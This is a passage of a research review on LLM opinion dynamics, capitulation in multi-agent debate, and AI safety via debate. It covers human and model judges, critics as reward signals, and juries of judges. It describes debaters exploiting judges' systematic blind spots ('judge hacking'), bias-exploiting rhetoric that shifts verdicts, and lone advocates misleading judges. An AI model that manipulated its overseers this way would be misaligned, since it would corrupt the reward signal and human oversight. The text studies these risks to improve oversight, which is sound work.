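Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, compared recent commercial models. In one experiment, five agents strongly supported subsidies for electric vehicles and five strongly opposed them. They debated for 20 rounds and filled in a six-question survey after each. The table shows how many agents ended on their original side and how far apart the group's opinions were, measured by the standard deviation on a scale from −1 to +1:

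| Model | Kept original side | Spread after discussion | Spread without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Without discussion, every agent kept its side, so discussion evidently caused the changes of side. The cause could have been the other agents' arguments or the writing of statements, since the control runs left out both. Most GPT-5.6 agents stayed on their side but became more moderate, which a count of final votes would not show. It is unclear whether Claude Opus 5 yielded too much, because an agent may have good reason to moderate an extreme opinion assigned by its instructions.

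GPT-4.1 agents that supported subsidies became more extreme during discussion, moving from an average of +0.67 to +0.91. Discussion probably did not cause this shift, because opinions spread even further apart when the agents had no discussion. Groups that started from neutral positions converged and did not split into camps.

The researchers also tested which mathematical models best described groups whose members had milder opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which members average each other's opinions but keep some attachment to their own first opinions, fitted GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 best in all five runs of each. For Claude Sonnet 5, a model with an added pull towards the extremes fitted better on the first issue, but the Friedkin–Johnsen model fitted best on a second, the four-day working week. This kind of averaging therefore describes several current language models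 fairly well, though not equally well on every issue.

Extreme members' influence on a group can fade or grow over time. In a simulated election in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first moved almost as far towards the extremists' views as agents using GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus, but the ordinary Claude agents reversed about 70% of that movement in later rounds. In a simulated financial crisis, drift towards the extremists increased over all five rounds. A one-round test could therefore overestimate extremists' influence in one setting and underestimate it in another.

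### Balancing the arguments

Human groups do not always polarize. Sunstein notes that groups in James Fishkin's deliberative opinion polls showed no systematic polarization, and he credits the materials that participants received, which set out claims on each issue. In ordinary experiments, the participants supply all the arguments. A debate protocol could likewise give agents the best case for each answer before they start. This would help most when all the agents lean the same way, since they might all fail to think of the opposing case.

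Fadel and colleagues tested a more elaborate method with several remedies for repetition and order effects. It removes names, merges near-identical arguments and brings back arguments for a side that has almost disappeared. Each agent answers twice, with the order of the two sides reversed the second time, and changes its position only if both answers move it in the same direction. An agent whose position stops changing must also consider an argument for the other side.

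With this method, the number of discussions that ended entirely on one side fell from 53 to 5, and the average final variance doubled. But variance still fell by at least half in 91 of the 108 discussions, typically about one round later than before. The model that measured the agents' positions also helped run the method, which may have made the results look better than they were. Because the questions had no right answers, the experiment can't show whether the method protects accurate views or just makes agents harder to persuade.

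### Networks and small groups

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether discussion helps people estimate quantities. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) let people revise their answers to factual questions after seeing other people's estimates. The estimates became more alike and people became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that group estimates improved in decentralised networks, where no participant had much more influence than the others. In centralised networks, a few well-connected people could lead everyone else to worse estimates.

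Decentralised networks helped because people with more accurate first estimates tended to revise them less. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their estimates are 100, 130 and 160, which average 130. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the average stays at 130, but if the accurate person doesn't move, it falls to 125. This benefit disappears when agents yield whether or not they are right, so a decentralised network may not help models that capitulate.

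Separate small groups offer more protection. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a crowd of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, first individually and then in groups of five that had to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual first answers. The groups did not influence one another, so a persuasive mistake in one could not spread to the rest.

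The same arrangement would limit the damage from capitulation among models. Suppose nine independent agents are each right 70% of the time and are divided into three groups of three. If each group adopts its majority answer, it is right 78% of the time, and a vote among the three groups is right 88% of the time. A direct vote among all nine, without discussion, would be right 90% of the time. Discussion would therefore have to raise each group's accuracy from 78% to about 81% before the small groups did better than the direct vote.

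## Do judges and panels of judges capitulate too?

Assigning each debater a side stops them from switching, but a bad argument can still make the judge abandon a right answer. To detect this, researchers have to know what the judge thought before the debate. Studies from 2023 and 2024 mostly compared judges' accuracy under different protocols. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that debate helped judges who could not see the text. By contrast, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found little benefit when judges and debaters had the same information. They also read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

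### How people changed their minds

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues asked judges for their answers before and after the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten technologies and discoveries that most people know little about. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research on them and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, writing simultaneously because the researchers' earlier work suggested that speaking second is an advantage.

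The 507 human judges took part in five experiments. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the main experiment, 92 people chose a statement, read a debate about it and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a consultancy experiment, 80 people questioned a single model that defended one of the statements. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference of two people, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among those who read debates.

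Since 41.3% is below chance, a debate that only confused people into guessing would also have raised their accuracy. The individual changes suggest the debates did more than that. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the true statement, while only 4 of the 38 (11%) who started out right switched to the false one. Guessing would have made these rates about equal. They were nearly equal in the consultancy experiment, where 16 of 39 people (41%) switched to the true statement and 18 of 41 (44%) to the false one. People apparently followed the consultant whether or not it was defending the truth.

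No group answered twice without reading anything, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. It is also unclear how much people learned about the wider topic. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question, a difference that could be due to chance.

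### Model judges start with more to lose

Carro and colleagues then gave the debates to language models weaker than the debaters. The table shows the results for models that were not told what to believe. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 10.5% | 35% |
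| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 1.2% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6.1% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 6.4% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 10.5% | 18% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2 gained significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's loss just missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. The paper's title suggests that people benefit from debate and weaker models do not, but much of the difference comes from where the judges started. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right before the debate, *a* the share of those that the judge abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Then

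accuracy after the debate = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

and debate raises accuracy only if *p* is below *c*/(*a* + *c*). At the rates measured in people, this threshold is 77%. A judge with those rates who started at Claude Sonnet 4's 85.3% would have fallen to 81.5%, so people who knew that much might have lost accuracy too. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash abandoned fewer right answers than people did and corrected a larger share of their wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers as often as people but corrected wrong ones only half as often. The correction rates are rough, because each model had only 14 to 30 wrong answers to correct.

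To get more judges with wrong beliefs, the researchers told some models to believe the false general claim and others to believe the true one. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 follow its instructions more closely. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one. This model therefore gave way to a single advocate but kept to the belief in its prompt when it heard both sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more open to correction, and debate raised its accuracy with the false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%.

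These results may reflect obedience more than judgement. The prompt included instructions to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, and a model could reasonably prioritize either instruction.

### Scoring movement towards and away from the truth

A judge should get separate scores for the share of its wrong answers that a debate corrects and the share of its right answers that a debate makes it abandon. Final accuracy doesn't show either, as in peer debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, changed 21 of its 196 answers, 10 for the better and 11 for the worse, so its accuracy was almost the same as if it had ignored every debate.

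Researchers should measure both scores against a control in which the judge simply answers again, and they should present the arguments in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B, one of three small open models in the same study, was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. Averaging the two results would make the model look like a weak judge, when it was mostly responding to the order of the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for the first or second argument.

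One of the two errors can also do more harm than the other. When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, accepting a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A developer might therefore use a judge that rejects some right solutions if it rarely accepts a wrong one.

### Moving a verdict without new evidence

Researchers can also test a judge by changing how one side argues while keeping the facts the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* with 369 people, each of whom read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's later speeches to exploit a known bias, by relying on an early claim, using logical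 fallacies, using professional jargon or making the speeches longer.

Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. There were too few judges to say which technique worked best. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language-model judges and pushed none of them the other way, so typical jargon or fallacies would probably have a smaller effect. But training would select for effective rhetoric in much the same way.

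Only 30% of people could say afterwards which side had used the technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Asking judges to name the deciding evidence before they vote might therefore help, but nobody has yet shown that it does. The people who mentioned physical evidence may have done better because they read more carefully.

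Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, which may just have been harder.

### When a critic gives a weak judge a better reward signal

The programming and puzzle experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* are closer to how developers would use a judge in training. A strong model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as critic and was free to agree, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution and no critic replied. The table gives gains in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones,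 so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The last two columns show how many of the judge's correct verdicts included its own check of the solution.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
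| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Without a critic, the proposer's defence made judges more likely to accept its solution, right or wrong, much as the human judges followed a lone consultant. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about the same share of right solutions.

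In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, although all five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them. The judges in those two pairings also checked less for themselves once a critic had spoken. Both problems occurred together, so we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered. If the critic had been much better than the judge, even an uncritical judge might have gained by deferring to it.

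Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the size of the gain depends on the prompt. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points. But a developer can easily test in advance whether a critic is better than the judge by having each separately label the same set of solutions with known answers and comparing their scores.

Limiting the debate to one critique, with no rebuttals, did not measurably change the judges' scores. In the pairings where the critic helped, 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same. Rebuttals may still matter in training, where a reply from the proposer made the weakened judge in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' study more reliable.

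### Errors that a debater can aim for

A judge's random mistakes average out over repeated readings, but systematic mistakes recur, and a debater that knows about one can steer the debate towards it. Researchers call this judge hacking. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased and context-sensitive judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

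Steering is a particular danger in debates that divide a large question into small ones, because the debaters influence which small question reaches the judge. Suppose that a dispute could end at any of 300 small questions and the judge is reliably wrong about 1% of questions. The chance that at least one of the 300 is among them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

so a judge that is right 99% of the time could still lose almost every debate to a debater that knew its weak points.

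*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests changing the rules to allow for such mistakes. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob that it is false. Before the debate, Bob chooses a method for selecting questions where he may replace the judge's answer with his own. The method can select only a small share of all questions, with the limit set to match how often people are thought to be wrong. If both play ideally, Alice can win only if her argument would survive that many errors, wherever they fall.

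The difficulty is deciding which questions the share covers. If it covers the questions people normally answer, debaters could steer towards strange questions that people nearly always get wrong, and all of these might fit within the 1%. Bob could also use his whole allowance on the few questions that Alice's argument needs, and defeat a true claim. If the share covers the questions that trained debaters raise, researchers can observe those questions, but they still have to find out how often people get them wrong.

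Another proposal is to use several judges with different weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), which shows that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and argues that diverse juries may limit the risk. In the example above, if three judges were each independently wrong about 1% of questions, the majority would be wrong on only 0.03%. The chance of a wrong verdict on at least one of the 300 questions would fall from 95% to about 9%, but it would stay at 95% if the judges had identical blind spots.

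Real models fall between these extremes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine judges made mistakes on the same items and found an average correlation of 0.391. The panel was therefore worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On those 51, no way of counting the votes could have given the right verdict, and a debater looking for weak points would aim for items like them.

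### How panels of judges performed

After the experiments, Carro and colleagues put human judges who had read the same debate into groups of three, forming 72 groups. When they weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Both increases amount to 14 groups and reflect the effect of reading the debate, since the voting rule was the same before and after. Weighting by confidence added only two correct groups.

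In another experiment, 127 human judges read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Most of the model panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed some members to hold the true general belief and others the false one. In half the panels the false belief had a majority of one, so accuracy started near 50%. The diverse panels mixed five models and gave each member a different demographic description.

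| Panel and rule | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, equal votes | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| 3 copies, votes weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| 3 copies, discussion, separate verdicts | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 3 copies, discussion until agreement | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 7 copies, discussion, separate verdicts | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 7 diverse judges, discussion, separate verdicts | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

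No voting rule significantly improved the models' accuracy, and seven judges did not do significantly better than three. Confidence was a poor guide for models because it mainly reflected the belief their instructions gave them. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy the most, though part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted the 16 or so panels (of 386) that never agreed as wrong. The net loss during discussion was 19 panels, so passing unresolved cases to a person might have avoided much of it.

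The minority members show who capitulated during discussion:

| Panel | Right minority members who switched | Wrong minority members who switched |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, minorities gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, and in the diverse panels the reverse was true. This contrast is clear with seven judges but could be due to chance with three.

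This fits the argument for diverse juries, but the diverse panels differed in both models and personas, so either could explain the result. They were also about ten points more accurate before the debate, partly because their members held the assigned false beliefs less firmly. A wrong minority member in such a panel may already have been inclined to drop its role. Diversity also didn't protect the judges during the debate, when the seven-judge panels' accuracy fell from 61.3% to 58.3%.

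Other evidence suggests that juries of similar models may improve little on a single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on deciding whether answers were correct. The best three-judge jury reached 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge, and no debate among judges did better than its strongest participant alone.

None of these experiments tests whether a jury protects against a debater that looks for the judges' mistakes, which is the strongest case for using one. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters fixed statements to defend, did not train them against the panel, and did not test diverse panels that vote without discussion. A proper test would train debaters against a single judge, a panel of copies of that judge, and a panel of different models that vote separately. For each, it would measure how many right answers the debaters learn to overturn and how many wrong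 ones they still correct.
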